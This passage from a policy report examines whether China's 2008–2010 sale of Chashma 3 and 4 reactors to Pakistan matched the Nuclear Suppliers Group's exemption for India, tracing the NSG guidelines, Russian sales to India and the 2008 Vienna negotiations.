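# China's Chashma Reactor Sales to Pakistan and the Question of Matching Exemptions

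## The nuclear export rule and its exceptions

Chashma is a nuclear power station in Pakistan's Punjab province, and all its reactors came from China. In 2004 China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose members agree on common rules for nuclear exports. One rule bars the sale of reactors to any country that keeps part of its nuclear programme closed to international inspectors, as both Pakistan and India do. In September 2008 the NSG exempted India from this rule after pressure from the United States. The following month, China agreed to build two more reactors at Chashma.

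China had supplied Pakistan for years before anyone proposed an exemption for India, so the timing of the Chinese sale alone does not show that India's exemption led to it. If one great power's favour to a partner does tend to prompt a rival to do the same for its own partner, negotiators of any common rule on a strategic technology, including AI, should expect one exception to lead to a matching one.

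### The treaty and the suppliers

The export rule builds on the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China meet this definition. All other members are non-nuclear-weapon states, which promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that none of their nuclear material goes into bombs.

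India first tested a nuclear device in 1974 and Pakistan in 1998, both after the treaty's cut-off date. Neither can join as a nuclear-weapon state unless the members amend the treaty, and neither will give up its weapons to join as a non-nuclear-weapon state. India had objected from the start that the treaty gave a permanent privilege to states that had tested before a certain date. Pakistan would not sign unless India did. Israel also stayed out.

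For export purposes, India and Pakistan count as non-nuclear-weapon states even though both have nuclear weapons, and this classification brings them under the rule. The NSG's official history, which appears in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), still uses the label for the two countries, which tested weapons in May 1998.

The NPT itself requires little of exporters. Article III.2 forbids members to supply nuclear material, or equipment made specially for it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless IAEA safeguards (the agency's inspections and accounting checks) apply to the material. Between 1971 and 1974, a committee of exporters led by a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, worked out what this meant in practice. The committee's reading, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), allows a member to sell to a country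 outside the treaty if the IAEA inspects the item sold and the nuclear material that passes through it, whether or not it inspects the rest of the country's nuclear programme.

India's 1974 nuclear test made the existing export controls look inadequate. Reitmann (2025) recounts in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* that India had taken the plutonium for its device from a reactor that Canada supplied and that used American heavy water. Seven supplier governments began meeting in London in 1975, and by 1978 a larger group had published guidelines. Although the Zangger Committee already existed, they formed a new body partly to bind suppliers that had not joined the NPT, especially France. The group was then inactive until 1991.

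A committee of the 1990 NPT review conference revived the idea of full-scope safeguards by recommending that suppliers consider a buyer's entire nuclear programme before selling. The NSG's members adopted this as policy in Warsaw on 3 April 1992. The IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992) contains their decision, from which the later dispute over Chashma stems.

### What inspectors see in Pakistan

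The Warsaw decision replaced item-specific safeguards with full-scope safeguards as the condition for a nuclear purchase. Under full-scope safeguards, the IAEA inspects all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, while item-specific safeguards cover only named facilities and material.

Chashma 1, the first Chinese reactor in Pakistan, shows how item-specific safeguards work. The IAEA's *Agreement of 24 February 1993* (1993), which Pakistan signed with the agency, covers the reactor, the fuel that China supplies for it, and any nuclear material the reactor produces, including later generations of plutonium. Pakistan undertakes not to use any of these for weapons, for any other military purpose or for any nuclear explosive. The same terms would apply to a copy of the reactor. The agreement takes its procedures from a 1968 safeguards system that predates the NPT's entry into force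 and is reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

Inspections also cover material that leaves Chashma. Before Pakistan moves spent fuel from the reactor to a plant that is not on the IAEA's list, it must notify the agency and wait until the two have arranged inspections there. The receiving plant is then added to a subsidiary list, but it is listed and inspected only while it holds Chashma material. The agreement safeguards this one reactor and its fuel fairly tightly.

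The IAEA does not inspect any of the reactors at Khushab, elsewhere in Punjab, where Pakistan makes plutonium for its weapons. A reactor there reportedly started up in April 1998 and produced weapons-grade plutonium, according to Kan (2015), in *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, a report for the US Congress. Pakistan has since built more reactors at the site. This breaks no treaty, because Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would forbid it.

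The inspected and uninspected parts of such a programme can still help each other. A country that buys fuel abroad for its power stations can keep its own uranium for bombs, and an engineer trained at an inspected plant can take a job at an uninspected one. Item-specific safeguards cannot detect either. Full-scope safeguards can do better because they leave no part openly uninspected. A supplier that insists on them also gives the buyer a reason to accept them.

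### Paragraph 4

The NSG wrote the Warsaw policy into paragraph 4 of its guidelines. The July 2011 text, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011), dates from the period of the disputed Chinese sales. Paragraph 4 is the same in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), except for spelling and one abbreviation. The NSG revised the guidelines again in April 2026, and the outline of them it presented in New York that May still lists comprehensive safeguards, also called full-scope safeguards, as a condition of supply in paragraphs 4 and 5 (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026).

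Under paragraph 4(a), suppliers should transfer items on the "trigger list" (reactors, fuel, enrichment plants and other goods made specially for nuclear use) to a non-nuclear-weapon state only when that state has a full-scope agreement with the IAEA in force. The buyer must also give assurances that, if the agreement ends, it will accept inspection of at least the supplied items and what they produce. If the IAEA can no longer carry out inspections, the supplier and buyer should devise their own checks, and a buyer that refuses them should return the goods on request.

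Although the clause refers to nuclear material in "peaceful activities", the NSG does not read it as letting a country exclude a declared military programme from safeguards. The NSG's history in the IAEA circular says the Warsaw policy covers all current and future nuclear activities, and concludes that only NPT parties and other states with full-scope agreements can benefit from nuclear transfers. India and Pakistan have no such agreements.

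Paragraph 4(b) makes an exception for safety. In exceptional cases, a supplier may sell to a state without full-scope safeguards if the transfer is "essential for the safe operation of existing facilities" and the IAEA inspects those facilities. The supplier should inform the other suppliers and, if appropriate, consult them. Fuel or a spare part might qualify. A new power reactor could hardly qualify, since it is not an existing facility. A supplier that wants to sell one to Pakistan therefore has to rely on a later exception.

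Paragraph 4(c), the grandfather clause, exempts from the full-scope safeguards policy any agreement or contract that a supplier had concluded by 3 April 1992, the day of the Warsaw decision. For a country that joins the guidelines later, the policy applies only to agreements it draws up after joining. China joined the NSG on 27 May 2004, so its cut-off is twelve years later than that of the founding members.

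The Warsaw statement exempted only "existing agreements and contracts" and had no provision for countries that joined later. That provision already appears in the Spanish text of a modification to the guidelines circulated by the IAEA, whose index dates the modification to November 1994. China joined almost ten years later, so the provision was not written as a favour to it. The drafters were addressing a general problem, that new members have already made promises when they join. But they did not define "agreement", which could mean a signed contract for a particular reactor or a general cooperation treaty under which two governments keep ordering reactors for decades. China defends its later sales by citing an agreement that predates its membership.

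Paragraph 4(d) limits what a supplier may do under either exception. The supplier should still sell only under IAEA safeguards that meet an agency standard for duration and coverage. Members also "undertake to strive for the earliest possible implementation" of the full-scope policy under their old agreements. This is stronger than the Warsaw statement, which only underlined the importance of bringing all supplies into line, but it is still only a duty to try, with no deadline. The drafters treated old agreements as something to phase out. It is hard to see how a supplier that keeps adding reactors under one is striving to implement the full-scope policy, whatever the text of 4(c) allows.

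Two other provisions affect any sale. Paragraph 4(e) lets each supplier make the rule stricter by adding its own conditions. Under paragraph 10, which applies "notwithstanding other provisions", suppliers are to approve a transfer only when they are satisfied that it would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. On paper this covers even a sale that the grandfather clause protects, but the supplier itself judges whether the condition is met.

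### Who decides what the rule means

The NSG has 48 member governments and decides by consensus. Paragraph 18 requires unanimous consent for any change to the guidelines. The guidelines have no legal force of their own; each government carries them out through its national export law, which can be binding at home. The group does not vote on individual sales, and its official history describes licensing as each state's prerogative. Reitmann points out that nobody verifies whether suppliers apply the guidelines correctly, although the IAEA verifies whether states keep their safeguards agreements.

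A government that wants to use one of the exceptions therefore decides for itself whether it applies, and that decision usually stands. Other governments can ask questions and object at the annual meeting, as they did when Russia invoked both exceptions for its exports to India before 2008 and when China invoked the grandfather clause in 2004. The objectors had no court to appeal to. Paragraph 17 provides for consultations, but these are chiefly about buyers that test a bomb or break their safeguards agreements, and it sets no penalty for a supplier that interprets an exception too broadly.

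The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus, which favors members who are content with the existing text. The United States needed the consent of every member, including China, to exempt India openly. The other members would also have needed China's consent to rewrite the grandfather clause and rule out China's reading of it. An exemption by common decision is therefore slow and difficult to obtain, while a supplier that exempts itself through its own interpretation mostly damages its reputation with the other members. How much governments care about that damage probably varies a good deal.

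### Chinese help to Pakistan up to Chashma 1

China's nuclear help to Pakistan began on the military side. In the 1980s, American officials came to believe that China had given Pakistan a bomb design, and A. Q. Khan, who ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, later wrote that China had also supplied weapons-grade uranium. China has denied helping Pakistan to build weapons. For the 1990s, Kan draws on the trade press and unclassified intelligence reports, which are not equally strong evidence. Suspicion that China was helping to build the Khushab reactor surfaced in 1994. In May 1996, with American sanctions under discussion, China promised to make only safeguarded nuclear transfers, yet US intelligence, in its report for the second half of that year, called China the "principal supplier" of Pakistan's weapons programme. Later reports are vaguer. In the report for the first half of 2003,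 US intelligence said only that it could not rule out continued contacts between Chinese organisations and the programme, and an American intelligence chief testified in 2004 that some Chinese organisations had acted without their government's knowledge. The evidence for substantial help before the pledge is much stronger than the evidence for help after it.

The civil cooperation is better documented. In 1986 China and Pakistan signed a general agreement on peaceful nuclear cooperation, under which China agreed to supply Chashma 1, a 300-megawatt pressurised-water reactor. China joined the NPT in March 1992, about three weeks before the Warsaw decision. In June 1992 the IAEA's board approved Pakistan's request for safeguards on the reactor, which has run since 2001. The Zangger Committee interpreted the NPT as requiring inspection of only the reactor and its fuel. China did not join the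 committee until 1997 or the NSG until 2004, so the full-scope rule did not bind it, and the sale of Chashma 1 broke no export rule that China had accepted.

### Matching, or selling anyway

In this report, an *exemption* is permission for a named state to receive what a common rule would deny it. The whole group may grant it, as the NSG did for India, or a single supplier may take it by acting on its own reading of the rule. A sale that an exception actually covers is not an exemption, so how one describes China's conduct depends heavily on the meaning of paragraph 4(c). A *counter-exemption* is an exemption that one great power makes for its own partner in response to a rival's exemption for another state. A *parity claim* is the argument that if one state outside the NPT was allowed something, another in the same position must be allowed it too.

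China's sale of reactors to Pakistan was a counter-exemption if China would have held back had the NSG turned India down in 2008. If China would have sold the same reactors in the same years anyway, the sale was not a counter-exemption, even if every official in Islamabad cited India when defending it. The truth may well lie in between. Without the Indian exemption, China might have sold fewer reactors, sold them later, or faced louder objections from governments that had not just made an exception themselves.

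The earlier sales give a baseline for this test. China signed the contract for a second reactor at Chashma on 5 May 2004, about three weeks before it joined the NSG and fourteen months before the United States and India announced their plan for nuclear cooperation in July 2005. India's exemption therefore cannot explain that contract. The one-month gap between the two decisions of 2008 is weak evidence of whether the first prompted the second. Reactor sales take long to negotiate, so a quick reaction to the September vote is unlikely. But the NSG had been discussing India since 2005, so China and Pakistan had about three years to anticipate the exemption and prepare a response.

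## Russian and American exceptions for India

Years before the United States sought an exemption for India, Russia was already selling nuclear goods to India under the exceptions in paragraph 4. It relied on the grandfather clause for two reactors at Kudankulam and on the safety clause for fuel at Tarapur. Both sales went through despite US objections.

### Kudankulam

Kudankulam lies on India's southern coast, in Tamil Nadu. Moody (1997), in *The Indian-Russian Light Water Reactor Deal*, traces the project to a Soviet offer of a 1,000-megawatt plant at the end of the 1970s. The talks were held up for years because India would not open all its nuclear sites to inspection, and the Soviet side eventually accepted safeguards on the plant and its fuel alone. The IAEA's board approved these safeguards in September 1988. On 20 November that year, Mikhail Gorbachev and Rajiv Gandhi signed an agreement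 for two 1,000-megawatt reactors. The Soviet Union would lend India the money, deliver a finished plant and supply fuel for the plant's lifetime.

By October 1989 the two governments had not even signed a contract for the design study, and in September 1991 they still disagreed about design and finance. Preliminary work stopped around the time the Soviet Union broke up. In March 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, decreed that foreign buyers of nuclear equipment must accept full-scope safeguards, and on 3 April Russia joined in the Warsaw decision. In October the chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission said the reactor deal had collapsed, although neither government had formally cancelled it.

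Russia revived the deal in late 1993, when its atomic energy ministry badly needed foreign currency. In January 1995 NSG members asked Moscow about reports of a new contract, and a Russian official said the sale would go ahead only if India complied with full-scope safeguards. India never did, and Russia dropped the condition. A government resolution of 8 May 1996 wrote Russia's own reading of the grandfather clause into national law by exempting all Russian nuclear contracts signed before 1992 from the revised guidelines.

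Russia had a fair case on the wording, since paragraph 4(c) exempts "agreements or contracts" and the two leaders had signed an agreement. American officials replied that the governments had signed nothing official in 1988 and that no money had changed hands, according to Wagner's *Russia, India Sign Secret Nuclear Energy Accord* (2000). Moody's chronology contradicts the first claim. The Arms Control Association's *Russia, India Conclude Nuclear Reactor Deal* reports that a year later a State Department official argued more narrowly that the 1988 deal contained no specific contracts or financial arrangements. But the paragraph does not require a contract if there is an agreement.

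A better objection would have been that the deal had changed since 1988. Russia's atomic energy ministry conceded in the 1990s that it was selling newer technology than the Soviet Union had promised. India now planned to build the plant itself with Russian equipment, and in 1992 it had acted as though the agreement was no longer in force. Reviving the deal was also hard to reconcile with Russia's duty under paragraph 4(d) to work towards full-scope safeguards.

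Russia and India signed the final contract on 6 November 2001, reportedly for $2.6 billion. A State Department official said that Washington did not expect India to divert the technology to weapons, but objected that Russia, a member of the NSG, was not keeping to the group's rules.

Russia did not stretch the old, grandfathered agreement any further, though it had reason to. Rediff's *Russia to build more N-reactors in India* (2005) reported that in May 2005 a Kremlin adviser said Russia might build more reactors in India but acknowledged international curbs. In January 2007 the two governments signed a memorandum on four more at Kudankulam. India hoped the original agreement would cover these, according to *No nuclear deal with Russia* (ibagchi, 2013). In November 2007 President Vladimir Putin refused, telling India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, that the agreement covered only the two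 units already under construction and that any others would have to wait for the IAEA and the NSG, according to World Nuclear News' *New Kudankulam units put on ice*.

In December 2008, three months after the NSG exempted India, Russia signed an accord for those four reactors, and its ambassador said it was ready to build ten more, the Arms Control Association reported. The seller, buyer and site were the same as when Putin had refused thirteen months earlier, so the accord is unusually good evidence that the NSG rule had kept Russia from making the sale.

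### Tarapur

Tarapur, in Maharashtra, has two small American-built reactors. The United States stopped fuelling them in 1980, six years after India's first nuclear test, and France took over the supply. On 16 August 2000 Russia agreed to send low-enriched uranium for the station's "safe operation", a phrase close to the wording of paragraph 4(b). A State Department official told Wagner that the deal "does not come close" to meeting the safety requirement.

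The State Department's deputy spokesman, Reeker (2001), said in *Russian Shipment of Low Enriched Uranium Fuel to India* that the "overwhelming majority" of NSG members had objected to the planned shipment at a December 2000 meeting because it was inconsistent with Russia's commitments. Russia shipped the fuel anyway in February 2001. Reeker called this a violation and urged Russia to cancel the arrangement. The IAEA had inspected the Tarapur reactors since 1994 (Arms Control Association, *Russia Ships Nuclear Fuel to India*), so the dispute was over India's other nuclear sites, which were closed to inspectors.

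The objections may have had some effect, because in December 2004 Russia announced that it would not supply Tarapur again. It reversed this decision some time after the United States and India announced their nuclear plan in July 2005, according to the Arms Control Association (2006). In March 2006 Russia agreed to sell about 60 tonnes of uranium for the station, again as a safety measure, as Rediff's *Russia to supply N-fuel for Tarapur* (2006) reported.

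This time the American reaction was mild. A State Department spokesman agreed that India needed fuel and objected only that India should first take the steps it had promised Washington. The United States could hardly object more strongly, because in the joint statement of July 2005 it had promised to encourage its partners to consider India's fuel request quickly. India's foreign ministry cited that promise in its defence of the sale (Embassy of India 2006).

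The safety argument was weak because an operator that runs short of fuel can shut a reactor down. Indian officials also wanted to keep Tarapur running for its electricity. On 14 March a spokesman said that the fuel would also provide "much needed electricity" to the western grid, according to the Embassy of India. By 23 August the uranium had arrived, and a minister told parliament that the station could now sustain production, according to the Lok Sabha's *Supply of Low Enriched Uranium by Russia* (2006). Paragraph 4(b) does not mention a need for electricity, although that is a good reason to buy fuel.

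The Carnegie Endowment (2017), an American research institute, puts Russia before China among the powers that tested the nuclear trade regime after the Cold War. The dates support this order, and Russia did not need an American example to stretch the exceptions for a partner. But the reversal over Tarapur suggests that American policy had reduced the consequences of such a sale more than two years before the NSG voted on India.

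### The joint statement and American law

President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Singh issued their joint statement on 18 July 2005. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* quotes Bush's promise to work for "full civil nuclear energy cooperation with India" and to ask Congress to change American law. Bush also pledged to seek an exception to the NSG's guidelines. Singh promised to separate India's civil nuclear sites from its military ones and open the civil sites to the IAEA. The main American motive was strategic. In *U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Cooperation Initiative*, Joseph (2005), then under secretary of state for arms control, told senators that a broad partnership with India served American security.

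Russia had claimed that existing exceptions covered its sales, but the United States openly sought to change the rules. In *Questions for the Record* (2005), U.S. officials told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that they would wait for a credible plan to separate India's civilian and military nuclear sites and then propose legislation. Ideally, they said, Congress would change the law before the NSG changed its guidelines.

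Singh presented the separation plan in March 2006. India would put 14 of its 22 thermal power reactors, some of them unfinished, under safeguards. It would leave out the other eight and two fast breeder reactors, a type that makes more bomb-usable material than it consumes. Six of the 14 were already under safeguards through older agreements, so the plan opened eight more reactors to inspectors. Milhollin (2006), who directed the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, thought even this worthless. In his Senate testimony, *U.S. India Nuclear Cooperation*, he compared India to a counterfeiter who lets the police search 14 rooms of a 22-room house. He argued that the eight closed reactors could make enough plutonium for dozens of weapons a year.

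American law already allowed a president to exempt a country from the usual conditions for nuclear trade. The president had to find that refusing would seriously harm American non-proliferation aims or endanger the common defence, and both houses of Congress had to vote in favour. The administration proposed instead that its agreement with India take effect after 90 days unless Congress passed a resolution blocking it, which the president could veto.

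The Hyde Act of December 2006 let the president negotiate with India but required Congress to approve the result. It would end American nuclear trade if India tested another weapon. It also limited American help with India's fuel stocks to what its reactors reasonably needed, since a large reserve might let India test a weapon and withstand the penalties. The Senate committee that worked on the law had worried about the precedent but thought its bill struck a proper balance, according to *Senate Report 109-288*. The two governments completed their bilateral agreement in July 2007.

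### Warnings that rivals would copy

Warnings about rival suppliers began within months of the joint statement. On 24 October 2005, the Congressional Research Service (2005) reported that critics feared suppliers such as China would use the deal to justify supplying Pakistan. The Arms Control Association wrote on 27 March 2006 that suppliers might seek exemptions for their own favoured customers or simply ignore the guidelines, and it cited Russia's new fuel deal for Tarapur as an example of the latter.

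Milhollin made the most definite prediction, testifying on 26 April 2006 that China would drop its controls for Pakistan and Russia would drop its controls for Iran. He reasoned that suppliers give up a market only because their competitors do the same, and that the NSG had maintained this restraint by applying one rule to every buyer. Once the United States made an exception for a friend, he argued, other governments would see no reason to keep refusing their own friends. He expected enforcement to suffer too, because each member has to stop its own companies from making forbidden sales, and a government would be unlikely to pursue a firm for selling to Pakistan what American firms were selling to India.

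Three weeks later, supporters of nuclear trade with India gave a similar warning. In *Nuclear India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, written on 18 May for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, Spring and Dillon (2006) said that Russia or China could cite the deal as an excuse for exempting client states such as Iran and Pakistan. They proposed replacing the exception with criteria that any nuclear-armed state outside the NPT might meet, including stable democracy and a clean record on passing nuclear technology to others. They thought India qualified and gave reasons why Pakistan did not. *Limiting the Damage*, an essay in The National Interest written while the deal was still a proposal, made the point more cautiously, saying that China and Russia might feel less inhibited about helping their "special friends".

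The deal's defenders dismissed these warnings. *Indo-US Nuclear Deal and Non-Proliferation* (Mishra, 2005), written for an Indian defence institute, called the argument about China and Pakistan "inappropriate and hollow". The Washington Times (2006) reported that Nicholas Burns, the chief American negotiator, said on 6 March 2006 that he saw no connection between what Iran was doing and what India wanted to do. Supporters also pointed out that India had not sold nuclear technology abroad, while Pakistan had admitted to sharing it with Iran, Libya and North Korea.

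Burns had much the stronger argument on Iran. Iran belonged to the NPT, and its problem was that it had broken its safeguards agreement. The full-scope rule therefore did not put it in the same class as India, and Russia needed no matching exemption to trade with it. The comparison with Pakistan is harder to dismiss, because Pakistan's position under the rule was exactly the same as India's. The difference in the two countries' records may be a good reason to trade with India and not Pakistan. But predicting what China would do depends on how China would view that difference, and the defenders said little about that.

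The forecast that China would keep supplying Pakistan was easier to make than others, because China was already supplying it. The Congressional Research Service reported a more specific fear, that China would use India's case to justify doing so.

### The IAEA agreement and Pakistan's letters

The NSG could not seriously consider the American proposal until India had a safeguards agreement. Negotiators finished a draft in March 2008, but the Communist parties that kept Singh's government in office opposed closer ties with Washington and delayed the agreement for months. Singh went ahead without them and survived a confidence vote on 22 July by 275 to 256. The IAEA's board approved the agreement on 1 August.

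The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal Reaches NSG Brink* describes India's safeguards agreement with the IAEA as the first of its kind. The agency normally negotiates a separate agreement for each facility in a country outside the NPT. India got a single umbrella agreement to which it could add facilities over time, and it said it would add the ones it had promised by 2014. The safeguards were still item-specific, and military sites stayed closed to inspectors. The preamble mentioned "corrective measures" that India might take if foreign fuel ran out, but did not define them. Indian officials hinted that inspections would last only as long as the fuel did. An IAEA source answered that a preamble creates no rights and that India could not end safeguards on its own.

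Pakistan, which sat on the IAEA's board, campaigned against the draft agreement. Its ambassador to the United Nations circulated a letter on 15 July, and its ambassador to the IAEA circulated a four-page letter on 18 July, which went to more than 60 countries, according to CBS News' *Pakistan Warns Of Nuclear Arms Race*. Pakistan argued that the agreement would recognise India as a nuclear-weapon state, let it divert imported fuel to weapons and raise the danger of an arms race. It wanted amendments, but it also demanded that whatever the board gave India "should be available as a model for other non-NPT states".

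Varadarajan (2008), in *IAEA safeguards grant India nuclear weapons status*, found it curious that Pakistan condemned India's safeguards agreement as dangerous while asking for the same thing. This makes sense as a bargaining position, because Pakistan could accept a rule that excluded both countries or one that admitted both, but not one that treated them differently. Pakistan made this claim to parity seven weeks before the NSG exempted anyone.

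The letter also complained that the board had not had the usual 45 days to consider the text. Officials in Vienna said the limit was flexible, and sources recalled that in November 2006 the board had cleared Pakistan's own safeguards agreement for a Chashma reactor within 48 hours. Pakistan did not force a vote, and the board approved India's agreement by consensus.

### Vienna, August and September 2008

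The NSG responded coolly when the United States first circulated a draft exemption for India in March 2006. Of the thirty delegations that spoke at the meeting, France, Russia and the United Kingdom were in favour, while most of the others, including China and Japan, had questions, many of them critical. The draft that the United States submitted on 6 August 2008 set no conditions, as India wished.

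When the group met on 21 and 22 August, members proposed more than 50 amendments. The most serious objections came from Austria, Ireland, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland, which the Netherlands joined to form what delegates came to call the Group of Six. These governments wanted conditions on trade with India rather than a complete ban. New Zealand's disarmament minister, Phil Goff, said that his country's proposals did not include membership of the NPT or the test-ban treaty, according to Scoop's *US-India civil nuclear agreement* (2008). The six governments' main demand was an end to supplies if India tested again. India called this unacceptable, and Russia and France did not want a committee to decide for them whether to stop supplies.

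The American position was awkward because American law already had a condition against Indian nuclear testing. On 2 September Howard Berman, who chaired the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, published answers in which the administration said that its promises of fuel were not meant to protect India from the consequences of a test. *Thirty words that saved the day* (Varadarajan, 2008) reports that at the Vienna meeting that opened two days later, New Zealand and Ireland asked why the NSG should require less than American law did.

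Germany, which held the chair, had urged India for weeks to issue a statement of its non-proliferation policy. On 5 September the Indian foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, did so, and repeated that India would continue its voluntary halt to testing. Norway, the Netherlands and others then suggested that the exemption refer to Mukherjee's statement. India agreed after some hesitation, and the resistance began to weaken. The main demands were much more limited by the end.

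| What members had asked for | What the group adopted |
|---|---|
| An automatic end to trade if India tests | A meeting if any member thinks one is needed, then action under the guidelines' consultation clause |
| A ban on enrichment and reprocessing exports, which can help make bomb material | The existing clauses urging restraint in such exports |
| An additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, as a condition | A note that India has committed itself to one |
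| Periodic review of India's conduct | Regular consultation, and notice to other members of approved sales |

American pressure secured the final agreement. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice telephoned foreign governments during the meeting, and American diplomats lobbied capitals through the night of 5 September. The group adopted the text by consensus the next day. One diplomat told Reuters that the adoption met with "complete silence" and that many delegates felt the Americans had pushed them into it, according to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*.

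### What the NSG adopted

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's exemption for India, *INFCIRC/734* (2008), allows members to sell it trigger-list items "notwithstanding" paragraphs 4(a), 4(b) and 4(c) of the group's guidelines, provided that the items are for peaceful use in civil facilities under IAEA safeguards. A parallel clause covers dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. The rest of the guidelines still apply.

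The group also "taken note" of steps that India had taken voluntarily:

- a plan to separate its civil sites from its military ones, with a declaration of the civil sites to the IAEA
- the safeguards agreement that the IAEA's board had approved on 1 August
- a commitment to sign an additional protocol for the civil sites
- a policy of not transferring enrichment or reprocessing technology to states that lack it
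- a national system of export controls
- a commitment to follow the NSG's own guidelines and control lists
- a continued halt to nuclear testing, and readiness to work for a treaty against making more material for bombs

Members adopted the exemption "based on" these commitments but "without prejudice to national positions thereon". Argentina and Brazil had asked for the second phrase to protect their own enrichment policy. Indian officials liked it because it would let a friendly supplier keep selling if others wanted to stop.

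India and some members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group interpreted the exemption differently. New Zealand declared that a nuclear test by India would make it "null and void", and Japan and Ireland made similar statements. India's *Statement by Minister of External Affairs Mr. Pranab Mukherjee* (2008) called the result a "clean waiver". The specialist blog Arms Control Wonk (2008) remarked that one side had to be wrong. India's reading is stronger in practice, since a single member could prevent the group from cutting off supplies.

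The exemption names India and sets no criteria that other countries could meet, so Pakistan could have done everything on the list without gaining the right to buy a reactor.

The United States also had to complete its own approval procedure, and Congress waived the Hyde Act's 30-day wait to do so. The House approved the bilateral agreement on 27 September by 298 votes to 117, and the Senate approved it on 1 October by 86 to 13. Bush signed the legislation on 8 October, according to Disarmament Diplomacy.

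### China at the meeting

Two days before the September meeting, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China had always played a "positive role" in the NSG and hoped the group would balance non-proliferation against the peaceful use of nuclear energy, Rediff reported. Most of what is known about the Chinese delegates' actions in Vienna comes from diplomats who spoke anonymously to Varadarajan (2008), in *Inscrutable Chinese Behaviour at NSG Meet in Vienna*.

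By their account, China quietly supported the Group of Six and on 5 September began to propose many small changes. It suggested wording that might let "other states" seek a similar exemption, which nearly every member rejected, including the Six. Later that evening, the Chinese delegates asked for an adjournment, saying they needed instructions from Beijing. Around midnight the two senior Chinese diplomats left the main room, and a junior official stayed behind. When the meeting broke up in the early hours, China was still holding out with Austria, Ireland, Japan and New Zealand. Japan gave way next, then China, and then the other three.

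The diplomats disagreed about what China had wanted. One from the Six thought China hoped that long delays would make India walk away and that the Six would be blamed. A European delegate doubted that China had ever meant to block the deal and thought it was annoyed that the Americans had not consulted it sooner. Dawn's *India disappointed by China's role* reported that India's national security adviser said he was "surprised and disappointed". Yang Jiechi, the Chinese foreign minister, professed shock at such reports. He said, correctly, that China had told India of its support before the group reached consensus, but it had done so only hours earlier.

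There is firmer evidence that China wanted the exemption to extend beyond India. Yang said publicly that China hoped the NSG would "equally address the aspirations of all parties" for peaceful nuclear power, according to Dawn's *China supported Pakistan at NSG*. *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG* (Hibbs 2011) also reports that China acquiesced in the American request while telling the group it favoured "non-discrimination". Neither phrase names Pakistan, but it is hard to think of another country China could have had in mind, since Israel, which was also outside the NPT, was not a client of China's.

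China could have withheld its consent until the group accepted wording that Pakistan could use, but it did not. It may have wanted to avoid a public quarrel with Washington and New Delhi, or it may have calculated that it could supply Pakistan without the group's permission, as Russia had supplied India.

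## China's sale of Chashma 3 and 4

On 18 October 2008, six weeks after the NSG exempted India, Pakistan's foreign minister, Shah Mahmood Qureshi, announced that China would help build two more reactors at Chashma. The two governments had signed the agreement days earlier in Beijing, during the first official visit of Pakistan's new president, Asif Ali Zardari. Qureshi said the reactors would add 680 megawatts of generating capacity but did not say when China would build them or what help it would give, according to AP's *China to help build 2 Pakistan nuclear plants* (2008).

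Rediff reported that the media had expected a wider nuclear pact like the American one with India, but Qureshi denied that the two governments were seeking one. Reporters asked him whether the new reactors would need the NSG's approval. He avoided the question and said Pakistan and China had cooperated in this field for a long time.

### Contracts and credit

Zardari had asked for the reactors during his visit, and officials began working out the terms after he returned. Pakistan's 2008–09 development budget put the cost of the pair at 137.3 billion rupees, NS Energy reported. The two sides meant to settle the details by 15 January 2009, but the financing took a year longer. In March 2009, a Shanghai design institute announced that it was going ahead with the design and that China Zhongyuan Engineering would be the general contractor.

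In February 2010 the two governments agreed on the financing, and in March Pakistan's cabinet approved its share of the spending. China would lend Pakistan 82 percent of the $1.912 billion cost, or about $1.57 billion, at low interest, according to a Pakistani newspaper report cited in World Nuclear News' *China discusses nuclear with Belarus, Pakistan* (2010). Pakistan would have to find the other $340 million or so. By July, The Washington Times (2010) gave the price as $2.4 billion. The higher figure may include fuel or interest, or be a later estimate.

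According to Sharad Joshi, an analyst at the US-based James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Pakistani officials called these terms extremely generous and implied that Pakistan could not have gone ahead without them. China was lending most of the money for a sale that also exposed it to complaints from other suppliers. This is hard to explain as ordinary export business, although a young reactor industry may accept poor terms to win foreign orders, and Pakistan was the only country that had bought a Chinese power reactor.

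Chashma 3 and 4 are small CNP-300 reactors, the same pressurised-water design that China had already supplied for Chashma 1 and 2. Each generates about 340 megawatts, or 315 after the plant's own consumption. Each of the Russian reactors at Kudankulam is about three times as large. Some early reports, including AFP's *China to build two nuclear reactors in Pakistan* (2010), gave 650 megawatts per reactor, which is roughly the combined output of the two.

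It is less clear when the construction contract became final. Mark Hibbs, a nuclear trade specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, said that officials of the China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC), the state company running the project, told him in March 2010 that they had already signed it. Kan reports that Chinese companies committed to building the reactors in June. CNNC had contracts for both by September at the latest, according to Dawn's *China firm aims to build big nuclear plant for Pakistan* (2010). Any of these dates is at least five years after China joined the NSG, so China could not defend the contract as an old one, as it had with Chashma 2, and needed an older agreement to justify the sale.

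### How China and Pakistan defended the sale

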